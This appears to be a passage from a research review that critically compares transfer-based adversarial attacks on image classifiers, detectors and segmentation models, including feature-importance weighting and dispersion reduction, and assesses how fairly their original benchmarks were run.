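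Computing the weights also requires a class label, which an attacker may not have for a street scene or a page of text. Even with the right label, the features a classifier uses to identify a dog may not be the ones a detector uses to find its edges. Importance-weighted attacks can still work on other tasks when the important features overlap, but the weights alone are no reason to expect that they will.

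In the 2026 benchmark, the choice of weights makes a large difference even among classifiers. FIA misled VGG-16 on 71.2% of images and a vision transformer on 12.6%, compared with 57.9% and 14.5% for MI-FGSM. BFA, a newer method that tries to separate features specific to the surrogate from those that other models share, reached 94.1% and 52.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the progress in this category to better weights. These results don't show whether the improvements carry over to detectors.

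*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) measured a similar trade-off on models that share a general-purpose backbone. Attacks aimed at one task were more effective on that task, but an attack aimed at segmentation reduced classification accuracy by only about half. Attacks on the features alone reduced performance on both tasks equally, and some were nearly as strong as the task-specific attacks. This supports Lu and colleagues' decision to avoid labels and task-specific losses, but not their choice to disturb the features by flattening them.

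### The original evidence under these rules

The table applies two of the rules from Zhao and colleagues to the original tests of dispersion reduction.

| Original test | Same settings for all attacks | Several step counts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and segmentation, published averages | No | No |
| Detection and segmentation, runs with 100 steps of size 4 | Yes | No |
| Four detectors at 20, 100 and 500 steps | Same number of steps; step size not given | Yes, three |
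| YOLOv3 and DeepLabv3 with a budget of 8 | Yes | No |
| Google Cloud Vision | No | No |

The test at 20, 100 and 500 steps comes closest to the recommended curve, but it left out YOLOv3, where the ranking changed between 20 and 100 steps. None of the original tests measured visibility beyond the largest change to a pixel value.

A more basic problem is that Lu and colleagues didn't compare dispersion reduction with any other feature attack. All four of their comparison attacks raise a classification loss, although two suitable feature attacks, TAP and one by Naseer and colleagues, had existed since 2018. The CVPR results therefore can't show that flattening is a better objective than pushing the features away from their original values.

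These results give a fairly clean comparison between flattening and a classification loss, because PGD and dispersion reduction differ mainly in the loss at matched settings. Dispersion reduction did clearly more damage to detectors. Its smaller lead over TI-DIM is harder to interpret, because TI-DIM's momentum, random resizing and gradient blurring can also be added to dispersion reduction. Lu and colleagues ran their attack without these additions, so the comparison may understate what flattening could achieve.

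SSP, another feature attack, beat dispersion reduction in every test by Yin and colleagues. It also did better in the averages that Zhang and colleagues measured at matched settings, but they used only classifiers as targets. On detectors, the comparison with DA by Haleta and colleagues comes closest to a fair test. They gave both attacks the same budget and reported PSNR as a second measure of visibility, although their other settings may have favoured DA.
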